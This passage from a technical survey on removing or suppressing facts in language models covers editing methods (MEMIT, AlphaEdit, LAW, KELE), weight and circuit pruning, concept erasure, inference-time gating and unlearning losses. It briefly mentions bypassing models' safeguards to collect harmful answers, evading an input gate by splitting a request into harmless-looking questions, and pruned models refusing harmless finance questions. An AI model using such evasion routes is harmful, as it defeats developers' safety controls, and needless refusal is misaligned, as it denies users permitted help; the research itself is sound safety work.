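$$\Delta = R K_1^T (C_0 + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}$$

*C*₀ is the average of *kk*ᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a setting that controls how much weight the old associations get. ROME makes the edited key retrieve exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT balances the new value against the old associations. In the orvite example, with *C*₀ as the identity, applying MEMIT once would move the output only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5), because old and new would have equal weight.

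MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It first calculates the residual stream at layer 8 that would make the model give the new object. Then it changes layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between the current and target values, runs the model again to get fresh keys, and changes layer 4 to supply a fifth of the remaining difference. It continues upwards to layer 8, which supplies all of the remainder. The keys need recalculating because each edit changes the input to the layers above it.

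After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave 96.7% of the new answers, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, close to the 27.0% it scored before editing. With repeated ROME edits, those figures were 21.0% and 0.9%.

### Protecting other facts

MEMIT still lets an edit disturb old facts if that makes the new ones fit better. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, removed this trade-off by confining the update to directions that protected keys do not use. They took their protected keys, *K*₀, from 100,000 Wikipedia triples and computed a projection matrix *P* that keeps only the unused directions, so that *PK*₀ = 0. Multiplying any update by *P* then leaves the protected outputs unchanged:

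$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

For later rounds of editing, a further term discourages changes to facts that earlier rounds have written.

The orvite example shows what this protection costs. Suppose the developer protects the neighbouring mineral, with the key (0.8, 0.6). The only direction it does not use is (0.6, −0.8), so

$$P = \begin{pmatrix}0.36&-0.48\\-0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}$$

If the edit must still reach its target exactly, the new matrix is

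$$W' = W + \frac{r\,(Pk)^T}{k^T P k} = W + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1.33\end{pmatrix}$$

This version leaves out the penalty on large updates in AlphaEdit's full formula. The protected mineral now stays unchanged, but the mineral with the key (0, 1), which the plain edit did not affect, shifts by (1.33, −1.33).

| Mineral | Key | Output before | After plain edit | After protected edit |
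|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orvite | (1, 0) | (1, 0), blue | (0, 1), green | (0, 1), green |
| Neighbour | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6), blue | (0, 1.4), green | (0.8, 0.6), blue |
| Third mineral | (0, 1) | (0, 1), green | (0, 1), green | (1.33, −0.33), blue |

Protecting the neighbour has moved the damage to an unprotected mineral. The update is also 1.67 times as large as before. It would be larger still if the protected key were closer to orvite's, and if the two keys pointed in the same direction, no edit could change one fact without changing the other. This is a problem for suppressing harmful knowledge, because the harmless facts that most need protection are often the ones whose keys are closest to the harmful fact's.

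Keys in real models have thousands of dimensions, so an edit has far more room to avoid protected facts, and the displaced damage may fall on directions that few prompts use. But real keys have at least a small component in almost every direction. Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the protected keys use it, is at most 0.01. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only facts whose keys resemble those in the sample.

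Llama 3 8B received 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. The table shows how often the model preferred the new object to the true one, and how often it still preferred the true object for neighbouring subjects. Each measure compares two answers, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Method | New object preferred | Same, for paraphrases | True object preferred for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
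| Before editing | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit did much better than the older methods, but the neighbours still lost more than 20 points. The proof that protected facts stay unchanged does not cover most of these neighbours, because they are not necessarily in the Wikipedia sample.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores on these measures for the original models, though performance broke down at around 5,000 edits. AlphaEdit also worked on Qwen2.5-3B, which preferred the new object in 99.8% of cases, but Gemma-2 2B did so in only 45.3%. Gemma-2 rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this breaks the assumption that a change to *W* reaches the residual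 stream unchanged. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but that result is hard to interpret because the model's scores were close to guessing even before the edits. A method that works on Llama may therefore not work on a new model.

### What to write in place of the fact

These methods need a new object to write. The choice is obvious when correcting a fact, but a developer who wants to remove one has to decide what the model should output instead, and each option reveals something to the user.

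The simplest replacement is a false answer, and CounterFact tests this kind of edit. A user who gets one wrong answer cannot easily tell an edit from an ordinary mistake. But the edited model can also generate further false claims that fit the new answer. After Meng and colleagues used ROME to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated the claim that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Acting on such claims might itself be dangerous if the subject is a hazardous material.

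False answers also reveal information to a user who can check them against a textbook or another model. A mismatch suggests that the developer thought the fact worth hiding. It also rules out one answer, which leaves two if only three were possible. Using the same false object for every fact in the forget set would be a mistake, since anyone who noticed the pattern could use it to find the other edited facts.

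Replacing the harmful answer with an empty one avoids adding a falsehood. *Large Scale Knowledge Washing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how to adapt MEMIT to do this by making the new object the marker that ends a text, so the model stops where the answer should be. However, the gap is easy to notice. If a model describes an invented mineral's colour, hardness and origin but stops abruptly when asked for its melting point, a user can infer that someone removed the melting point. By asking many questions, the user could reconstruct much of the forget set, though not the answers, which would show an attacker what to look for elsewhere.

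A refusal is clearer to an honest user, but "I can't help with that" identifies the fact as sensitive and suggests that the model may still store it. "I don't know" reveals less, provided the model gives the same reply about things it never learned. Refusals may also be harder to confine to one relation. ROME computes its key from the subject's name alone, so the new value is present whenever the name appears. A value that encodes "Paris" should have little effect when someone asks how tall the Space Needle is, but one that encodes a refusal could block that question too. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a separate round of training to teach the model to answer "I don't know".

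### Removing a fact without a replacement

Wang and colleagues argue that writing a new object for every unwanted fact uses up some of a model's limited capacity and may disturb its other abilities. Their method, LAW (Large Scale Washing), tries to disrupt the old association without specifying a new one.

In principle, a developer could fit *W* again using every key and value it stores except the unwanted ones. Nobody can list all of those pairs, so LAW looks for a change Δ that moves the outputs for the unwanted keys, *K*ᵥᵥ, as far as possible while limiting movement elsewhere:

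$$\max_{\Delta} \|\Delta K_w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\|\Delta K\|^2}{\|K\|^2} \le \beta$$

*K* again holds the keys of ordinary text, ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and β sets how much disturbance to allow. Each unwanted key comes from the last token before the answer, such as "by" in "ChatGPT is developed by", so it reflects both the subject and the relation.

This objective depends only on how far the output moves, regardless of direction. In the orvite example, LAW would move the output as far from (1, 0) as β allows, and any direction would score equally well, including one that made orvite even bluer. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting point. LAW starts from the changes that MEMIT makes when it writes the end-of-text marker, then sets β to allow 10% more disturbance than those changes cause. Before editing each layer, it checks which facts the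 model still recalls and works only on those.

In tests on GPT2-XL with a fixed β of 0.2, LAW removed far more knowledge when it started from MEMIT's changes than from a random start. After a random start, the model could still answer questions about 88.5% of the facts it had known in zsRE, a question-answering dataset, compared with fewer than 0.1% when LAW started from MEMIT's changes. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to random starts getting stuck in poor solutions, but the objective may also contribute because it does not distinguish between directions.

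The large-scale test used a set of 332,036 facts built from Wikipedia. Most needed no removal, because GPT2-XL could answer only 26,896 of them and GPT-J only 40,182. The table shows the share of those facts that each model could still answer after the removal, and its average accuracy on three other tests: predicting the last word of a passage, choosing a sensible ending for a description, and answering school science questions.

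| Method | GPT2-XL: facts left | Other tests | GPT-J: facts left | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 100% | 51.1% | 100% | 65.6% |
| MEMIT, empty answer | 29.7% | 50.3% | 25.4% | 64.4% |
| LAW | 19.3% | 48.3% | 13.9% | 63.2% |

The last figure is the average of the three scores in the paper's appendix, but its main table gives 63.9%. LAW removed more facts than MEMIT and did slightly more damage. It still left over 5,000 facts in each model, which might be acceptable for trivia but not for a list of hazardous facts. Raising β removes more facts but does more damage. On CounterFact, raising the allowed disturbance from 10% to 50% above MEMIT's cut the share of facts left in GPT2-XL from 10.9% to 6.6%, but accuracy on the other tests fell from about 49% to 46%.

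The removal still worked fairly well when Wang and colleagues reworded the questions. Unedited GPT-J answered 50.6% of the paraphrased CounterFact questions, compared with 26.2% after MEMIT and 14.9% after LAW. Their check on unrelated knowledge is less convincing, because GPT2-XL scored only 0.085 out of 1 on 1,000 other Wikipedia facts before any editing, which left little room for the score to fall. After LAW, the score was between 0.074 and 0.085, depending on which facts had been removed.

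The paper's examples show what a model outputs when nobody chooses a replacement answer. After LAW, one model gave Denmark as the country of the chess player Magnus Carlsen, who is Norwegian. It answered "None" when asked which fictional universe the superhero Mister Miracle belongs to, and completed a sentence about a man who speaks Portuguese with "iban chat". So LAW can produce a false answer, an empty one or nonsense, and the developer does not control which. Denmark is also near Norway, so a user who suspected an edit might try neighbouring countries next.

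Wang and colleagues tested only GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both several years old. When they tried to adapt MEMIT to Llama 2 7B, its success rate was at most 75%, perhaps because they had not found the right settings. On the older models, it was at least 96%. They judged success by whether the right answer appeared in the next ten tokens, which tests only for suppression.

### Pushing the old answer down

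An edit can succeed on its own test while the old answer remains a strong candidate. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *KELE*, measured this using logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. Their retain score is the number of standard deviations by which the old object's logit exceeds the average:

$$RS = \frac{z_{old} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

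In unedited GPT-J, the retain scores for the facts chosen for editing were mostly between 10 and 15. After editing with ROME, the scores were lower, though many remained between 5 and 10. The old answer no longer ranked first, but it still scored far above a typical word.

This residue matters when a question depends on the fact without asking for it directly. Zhang and colleagues used ROME to change the founder of the aircraft maker Junkers from Hugo Junkers to Carlos Slim. GPT-J then named Slim when asked who founded the company. But when asked for the capital of the country where the developer of Junkers held citizenship, it still gave its original answer, "Berlin". In general, the higher the retain scores after an edit, the more often the model gave the original answer to such questions. This multi-hop leakage comes from the edited fact itself rather than through the supporting facts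 around it.

KELE changes only the third step of ROME, the search for a new value. ROME looks for a value that makes the new object likely. KELE also penalises values that leave the old object near the top:

$$L_{erase} = \max(0,\; z_{old} - z_{(m)})$$

Here *z*₍ₘ₎ is the *m*-th highest logit. The main experiments use *m* = 3, so the penalty disappears once the old object ranks third or lower. KELE then inserts the new value with the same matrix formula as ROME.

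Zhang and colleagues tested it on MQuAKE-3K, a set of 3,000 cases in which at least one fact changes and the model must answer questions that take two to four steps. They used three prompt styles, and the table shows the averages.

| Method | Llama 2 7B: old answer | New answer | GPT-J: old answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 48.4% | 7.7% | 35.2% | 5.5% |
| ROME | 37.3% | 14.0% | 18.4% | 14.6% |
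| MEMIT | 33.8% | 17.1% | 27.4% | 9.1% |
| KELE | 27.4% | 19.0% | 13.3% | 16.4% |

For a developer who wants to remove a fact, the most important measure is how often the model still gives the old answer. KELE had the lowest rate on both models, but Llama 2 still gave the old answer more than half as often as before editing. Prompts that told the model to reason step by step led to more old answers. With these prompts, Llama 2 gave the old answer 34.6% of the time after KELE, down from 66.8% before editing.

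The penalty is better suited to correcting outdated answers than to removing harmful ones. Third place is low enough to keep an outdated answer out of most replies, but anyone who could inspect the model's top candidates would see a harmful answer there. A developer could choose a larger *m*. In the experiments, this kept reducing the number of old answers, while the share of correct new answers levelled off or fell, which matters less if nobody needs the new answers.

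Lowering an object's probability for one subject can also lower it for others. If an edit makes "blue" less likely as the colour of orvite, the model may become less likely to give "blue" for minerals that are blue. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and try to limit it by applying the penalty only while the old object ranks near the top. On CounterFact, the true object stayed ahead for 81.7% of neighbouring questions after a KELE edit to Llama 2, compared with 81.9% after a ROME edit. On GPT-J, the figures were 76.4% for KELE and 76.0% for ROME, so the extra penalty did no measurable harm to neighbours in these tests.

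The step that Zhang and colleagues call "knowledge erasure" lowers a score at the model's output, and the retain score measures that same output. The retain score by itself is therefore evidence of stronger suppression rather than erasure. KELE also edits only one layer (layer 5 in Llama 2 and layer 7 in GPT-J), so any copies of the association in other layers remain.

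## Cutting the weights and pathways that carry harmful knowledge

ROME, MEMIT and their successors make a model give a different answer by adding a correction to its weights. A developer could instead remove individual weights, connections between the model's components, or the parts of the MLPs that encode a concept. Removal doesn't require choosing a replacement answer, but it spares harmless knowledge only if the model stores harmful knowledge somewhat separately.

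### Switching off individual weights

In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) searched GPT-2 models for what they call knowledge-critical subnetworks, small sets of weights needed to reproduce particular facts. They removed a subnetwork by setting its weights to zero and leaving the other weights unchanged.

Nobody could try every combination of weights, so they trained a mask, a list of on-off switches with one for each weight. If *θ* stands for the model's weights, and *m* is 1 for each weight to remove and 0 for the rest, the remaining model has the weights

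$$\theta' = (1 - m) \odot \theta$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Training works by small adjustments, which an on-off switch does not allow. Bayazit and colleagues therefore gave each weight a score between 0 and 1, removed the weights that scored above 0.5, and let training adjust the scores. They balanced four losses:

1. For the target facts, the remaining model's predictions should be close to a uniform distribution *U*, in which every word in the vocabulary is equally likely. The loss is $D_{KL}(U \,\|\, f_{\theta'})$, where *D*ₖₗ measures how far apart two probability distributions are.
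2. For other facts, predictions should stay close to those of the original model, with the loss $D_{KL}(f_{\theta} \,\|\, f_{\theta'})$.
3. The same loss applies to ordinary text from Wikipedia, so that the model can still write.
4. A penalty on the average score keeps the number of removed weights low.

Seven of the targets were small clusters of 11 to 19 triples from WordNet, a database of word meanings, such as (car, is a, vehicle). Three larger clusters, of 36 to 40 triples, came from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense knowledge. Bayazit and colleagues measured the damage by perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts the right words. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the right word in case *i*, then

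$$PPL = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 in 4 would have a perplexity of 4. The table shows results for GPT-2 small, averaged over the seven WordNet clusters. The mask covered only the upper half of the layers, and the percentages are of the weights in those layers.

| What was removed | Share | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
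|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting perplexity) | 0% | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| Chosen weights | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Chosen neurons | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons | 4.7% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

Removing the chosen weights made the target facts much less likely and left other facts almost unchanged. Removing the same number at random had little effect on the target facts and did more damage elsewhere. Results for the ConceptNet clusters were similar. The effect held across 20 other ways of phrasing the facts and in the three larger GPT-2 models, where perplexity on the target facts rose by an average of 256 to 5,780.

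The second loss was essential. Without it, perplexity rose by about 21,000 on the target facts but also by about 1,700 on the others, apparently because the easiest way to suppress a few facts is to damage recall in general.

GPT-2 small ranked the correct word for the target facts about 45th on average before the cut and 366th afterwards, so the experiment mostly weakened associations that were already weak. Although the mask removed only 1.4% of the roughly 42 million weights it could remove in the model's upper half, that is still about 600,000 weights for clusters that averaged 14 facts.

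Bayazit and colleagues also repeated the search from different random starting points. Two searches for the same facts typically shared only 3–4% of their weights. On three of the clusters, removing the weights found by one search raised perplexity on the target facts by 379 on average. Removing the weights from all three searches raised it by 1,984, and raised perplexity on other facts by 45. The much larger increase implies that the first cut left some of the weights supporting the target facts in place. This fits Hochman and colleagues' finding that models usually have more than one route to a fact.

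Fine-tuning reduced the effect of a cut. In another test, Bayazit and colleagues removed the weights that carried the facts needed to answer 363 common-sense questions, then trained the model on similar questions. When they trained only the output layer, the cut model was 14.4 percentage points less accurate than an uncut model trained the same way. When they trained more of the model, the gap was about 4 points.

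### Cutting connections between components

A developer can also block the connections between components instead of removing weights. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) did this in *Circuit Breaking* to make GPT-2 small less toxic. They represented the model as a graph with 11,611 edges and 158 nodes: the input, the output, 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. Each later component normally receives the sum of all earlier outputs. To cut an edge, they removed one earlier component's output from the sum that one later component received. Other components still received that output.

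They chose the edges by training a mask, much as Bayazit and colleagues did for weights. An edge from component *A* with mask value *w* passes on

$$w\,v_A + (1 - w)\,\mu_A$$

where *v*ₐ is the component's real output and *μ*ₐ is a replacement, either zero or the component's average output. The mask starts at 1 everywhere, which leaves the model unchanged. Training then rewards good predictions on ordinary web text and poor predictions on highly toxic forum posts, with a growing penalty on the number of cuts. At the end, every mask value becomes 0 or 1.

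This process selected 12 edges when the replacement was zero. Cutting them lowered the average toxicity of the model's replies to toxic prompts from 0.458 (0.453 in the paper's results table) to 0.328, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the replacements were average outputs, the process selected 84 edges, and cutting those worked somewhat better. The table compares both cuts with fine-tuning on the same objective. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a higher loss means worse predictions.

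| Version of GPT-2 small | Toxicity, all toxic prompts | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 edges cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.009 | 0.008 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

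Fine-tuning almost eliminated toxic replies, but it left the model much worse at continuing ordinary text that followed something toxic. The cuts avoided that damage but removed much less of the toxicity.

The cuts also hardly changed how well the model predicted toxic text, although the training aimed to make those predictions worse. With 84 edges cut, the predictions even improved slightly. The cuts reduced the toxic language the model produced but left its knowledge of such language largely intact.

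The method is probably less suited to removing facts than to reducing tendencies such as toxicity. The edge that brings "Seattle" to the output when someone asks about the Space Needle presumably also carries the locations of other buildings, so cutting it would block those too.

### Removing a concept from the MLPs

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) describes a more precise method called PISCES. It removes everything a model knows about a concept, such as Harry Potter or golf, so the developer does not have to list triples. This corresponds to isolating a node in the fact graph. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore classes PISCES as concept erasure and treats knowledge editing separately.

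An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons:

$$MLP(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Here *a*ᵢ measures how active neuron *i* is for the current token, and *v*ᵢ is a fixed list of numbers that the neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active. These lists are the columns of the matrix *W* that ROME edits. One list may mix several concepts, so deleting it could remove harmless knowledge too. PISCES separates these concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a model's internal states as combinations of "features", each ideally standing for one recognisable concept. The procedure has four steps.

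1. Find the concept's features by checking which words each feature makes most or least likely. A person reviews the selection.
2. Measure how much of each chosen feature every neuron's list contains, and select the lists that contain a lot of it.
3. In those lists, replace the amount of the feature with zero or a negative number.
4. Rebuild each list from its features and put it back into the model.

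Suppose a neuron's list contains 3 units of an "orvite" feature and 2 units of "blue", and the largest amount of "orvite" in any list is 4. If the threshold is half the maximum, PISCES selects this list, because 3 is more than 2. At an edit strength of 1, it then changes the 3 to −4 and leaves "blue" at 2. The neuron now pushes the model away from words about orvite whenever it is active. At any strength above zero, PISCES both deletes the concept and writes an opposing signal into the weights.

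Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed 11 concepts from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, one at a time. They compared PISCES with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two unlearning methods, RMU and ELM. The table shows the Llama results as percentages of the original model's scores. "Similar topics" covers questions about related subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* when the removed concept is Harry Potter.

| Method | Questions about the concept | Similar topics | MMLU | Concept, after retraining |
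|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 24.5% | 58.7% | 92.8% | 100.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 73.6% | 77.2% | 80.7% | 102.3% |
| ELM | 21.2% | 71.1% | 98.2% | 103.1% |
| RMU | 8.3% | 86.7% | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| PISCES | 7.7% | 87.6% | 99.4% | 65.4% |

Before retraining, PISCES and RMU performed almost equally well on Llama. The difference was clearer on Gemma, which kept 84.1% of its score on similar topics with PISCES and 77.2% with RMU.

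The last column reports a test of whether the knowledge was still in the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues retrained each edited model on text about the concept, with passages that answered the test questions removed. After PISCES, retraining raised Llama's accuracy from 7.7% to 65.4% of its original level. After every other method, accuracy recovered to at least 93% of that level. The retraining text should not have supplied the answers, so most of them must have survived in the weights. PISCES suppressed the concept more durably than the other methods but did not erase it.

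The method also depends on how cleanly the autoencoder has isolated the concept. It worked best for golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, which had clear features of their own, and worse for uranium, which did not. This is discouraging because uranium is closer than golf to the knowledge developers would want to remove. Removing concepts that needed more features tended to lower MMLU scores more, probably because each rebuilt list contains a small error.

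PISCES has two other gaps because of how models recall facts. It edits only MLPs, so it leaves any knowledge in attention heads intact. It also identifies features by their effect on output words, a method that is less reliable in the early layers, where Geva and colleagues found that models load a subject's properties.

### Blocking recall while the model runs

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can intervene in each answer without changing any weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) describes GUARD-IT, a method that intervenes only when a question comes close to a forbidden topic.

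The method first sorts the forget set into clusters of similar texts. It runs each cluster through the model and averages the residual stream at one fairly early layer to get a direction for each topic. It does the same for the retain set, and later subtracts whatever the two have in common.

When a question arrives, a small separate model compares its text with the centre of each cluster. If no cluster is similar enough, the main model answers as usual. Otherwise, GUARD-IT combines the matching directions into one vector *v* and turns the residual stream *h* away from it:

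$$h' = (h - \alpha v) \cdot \frac{\|h\|}{\|h - \alpha v\|}$$

The fraction restores the original length of *h*, because a change in length can disrupt later layers. The setting α controls the strength of the edit. Turani and colleagues scale *v* to about the length of a typical state, so at α = 0.2, their setting for the two smaller Llama models, the edit rotates *h* by at most about 12 degrees.

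They tested it mainly on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors that a model first learns and then has to forget. In all six combinations of Llama model and forget set, general performance stayed within 0.01 of the original. The gate is essential to this, because when they applied a single direction to every question, the smallest model's general performance fell to zero.

Turani and colleagues also compared redirection with refusal by keeping the same gate but having it add an instruction to refuse. On the smallest Llama model, this scored 0.13 for forgetting when the forget set was 1% of the authors, compared with 0.68 for the rotation. The score depends on the probability the model assigns to the true answers, which an instruction to refuse hardly changes. After the rotation, a statistical test found no difference between the model's behaviour on the forgotten questions and that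 of a model that had never seen them. The test did find a difference when the forget set was 5% of the authors.

GUARD-IT leaves all the knowledge in the weights, as Turani and colleagues acknowledge, so it offers no protection once someone can download the model and run it without the gate. It has practical advantages for a closed model. Preparation takes one to eleven minutes on one graphics processor, and a developer can inspect or withdraw each request later. It also resisted seven families of jailbreak. Its weak point is probably the gate, which checks only the wording of a question, so someone who asks separately for harmless-looking facts and combines the answers may never trigger it.

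### Harmful answers and the facts behind them

Each of these methods tries to remove certain facts or habits, but none of the experiments shows whether one kind is easier to remove than the other. A 2026 pruning study tried both with the same method. (Pruning means setting weights to zero.) Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, first collected harmful answers from models whose safeguards they had bypassed. They then estimated how much each weight contributed to those answers:

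$$I(W_{ij}) = W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

*L* is the model's loss on a harmful answer, which is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability. The score approximates how the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. A negative score means the loss would rise, so the weight helps produce the answer. Orgad and colleagues ranked the weights by this score, left out any that were also important for ordinary tasks, and set the remaining top-ranked ones to zero.

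Removing only 0.0005–0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in Llama 3.1 8B) usually made the models give far fewer usable harmful answers under the jailbreaks tested. The reduction exceeded 99% for one family of attacks on all three models, but it was only 44% for Llama on another. Removing random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model had almost no effect, so the choice of weights mattered. The pruned models largely kept their general abilities, although they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless questions, including some about personal finance.

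Pruning weights chosen from one type of harmful answer also affected other types. Pruning for malware, for example, reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. These subjects share few facts, so the weights probably support giving harmful answers rather than the facts in them. Consistent with this, the pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their dangers, and fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. However, recovery was incomplete, and some answers had the form of harmful instructions without useful content.

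Orgad and colleagues then used the same method on factual knowledge. They scored weights by their contribution to answering 1,000 trivia questions and again protected the weights that ordinary tasks needed. This time, they could not remove the targeted knowledge without affecting other abilities. As the models lost factual accuracy, their ability to produce harmful answers fell roughly in proportion, in all three models and across a range of pruning levels. They suggest that factual recall shares basic language mechanisms with many other abilities.

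This is the most direct evidence that removing knowledge is harder than removing a behaviour, but the trivia questions covered all kinds of subjects, so the experiment targeted factual recall as a whole. It does not rule out removing a few facts cleanly, and the work on WordNet clusters and PISCES concepts came closer to doing that. Some of the joint decline may also have a simpler cause than shared weights, because the test for harmful answers gives credit for specific information, and a model that recalls fewer facts can provide less of it.

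Training history may explain part of the difference. Orgad and colleagues compared models before and after alignment training, which includes teaching a model to refuse. Pruning reduced harmful answers by 92.2% in the aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B and by 47.5% in the version without alignment training, with a loss of up to 5 percentage points in trivia accuracy. In a series of checkpoints from another model, most of the separation that did not depend on refusals appeared only late in alignment training. Developers train models to treat harmful requests differently, but they do not normally train them to store hazardous facts apart from harmless ones. Some researchers do this so that they can detach the hazardous part later.

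For a developer, this kind of pruning is an alternative to refusal training rather than to knowledge editing. It makes a model worse at writing a harmful answer even when a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing. The model can still answer ordinary science questions, however, and someone with enough expertise could combine those answers into the harmful one. Anyone who can retrain the model can also recover most of the harmful behaviour.

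### Whether neurons have one job

How cleanly a developer can cut out facts depends partly on whether each neuron has a single function. Many researchers have long thought that neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that each has several unrelated functions. If so, removing a neuron to delete one fact could also damage unrelated knowledge. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts that rarely interfere with each other. PISCES therefore needs an autoencoder to separate the concepts before it edits them.

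In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. He had helped to establish the view he was disputing. One of the best-known examples cited for that view was a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks that it detects a V shape common to both. He calls the general pattern "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one function and adds related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

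His figures for language models come from preliminary audits. According to the newsletter thezvi, he found that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. (A pole is one direction of a neuron's activity, positive or negative.) Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023, but now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. These two figures are not directly comparable because the tools and the standard for success have both changed.

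Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they have found everything. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center was harsher, estimating that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

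Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a technical companion paper was still to come when these reports appeared. His examples make a reasonable case that some neurons are less arbitrary than they looked. But Nanda's objection about definitions matters more for removing knowledge than for understanding a model. Someone who wants to know roughly what a neuron does can ignore its minor functions, but a developer who deletes the neuron removes those too.

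That loss can be large. When Bayazit and colleagues removed whole neurons from GPT-2 small instead of separate weights, perplexity on unrelated facts rose by 22.2, against 8.3 for a random cut of the same size. They suspect superposition is the cause. Cammarata would expect better results from a modern model because he finds that larger models have narrower neurons, but his percentages measure what neurons respond to, not what a model loses without them.

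Even if Cammarata is right, removing neurons might not remove harmful knowledge cleanly. A neuron with a single function may still be only one of many that contribute to a fact, so removing it could leave the fact in place. And if neurons group related things together, removing one would mostly damage the harmless facts closest to the harmful one, whereas superposition would spread the damage across unrelated subjects. For example, a neuron that responds to poisons in general would help the model answer a toxicologist treating a patient as well as someone planning to poison one.

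## Training a fact away while protecting its neighbours

Fine-tuning, unlike editing or pruning, does not require a developer to first find the weights behind the harmful fact. The developer supplies examples to forget and examples to keep, and training adjusts whichever weights best achieve both. The outcome depends heavily on these examples. A knowledge graph can help the developer choose them because it shows which harmless facts are close to the harmful one.

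### Lowering the probability of one answer

Gradient ascent is the simplest way to train a fact away. If *π*_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the current model gives to answer *y* after question *x*, training minimises

$$L_{GA} = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This loss has no lower limit. Even after the answer's probability has fallen to one in a million, training pushes it towards one in a billion about as hard as before, which damages the rest of the model. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that gradient ascent alone quickly reduced a model's general performance to zero and its output to gibberish.

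Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), compares the current model with a frozen copy of the original, *π*₀:

$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

For each example, the gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

$$W = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

At the start *r* = 1, so *W* = 1 and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely, *W* shrinks and weakens the updates. A larger *β* makes this happen sooner. When the answer has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability, *W* is about 0.02 if *β* is 1, but still 0.77 if *β* is 0.1. In a simplified model, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent drifts from its starting point in proportion to the number of training steps, while NPO's drift grows only with the logarithm of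 that number.

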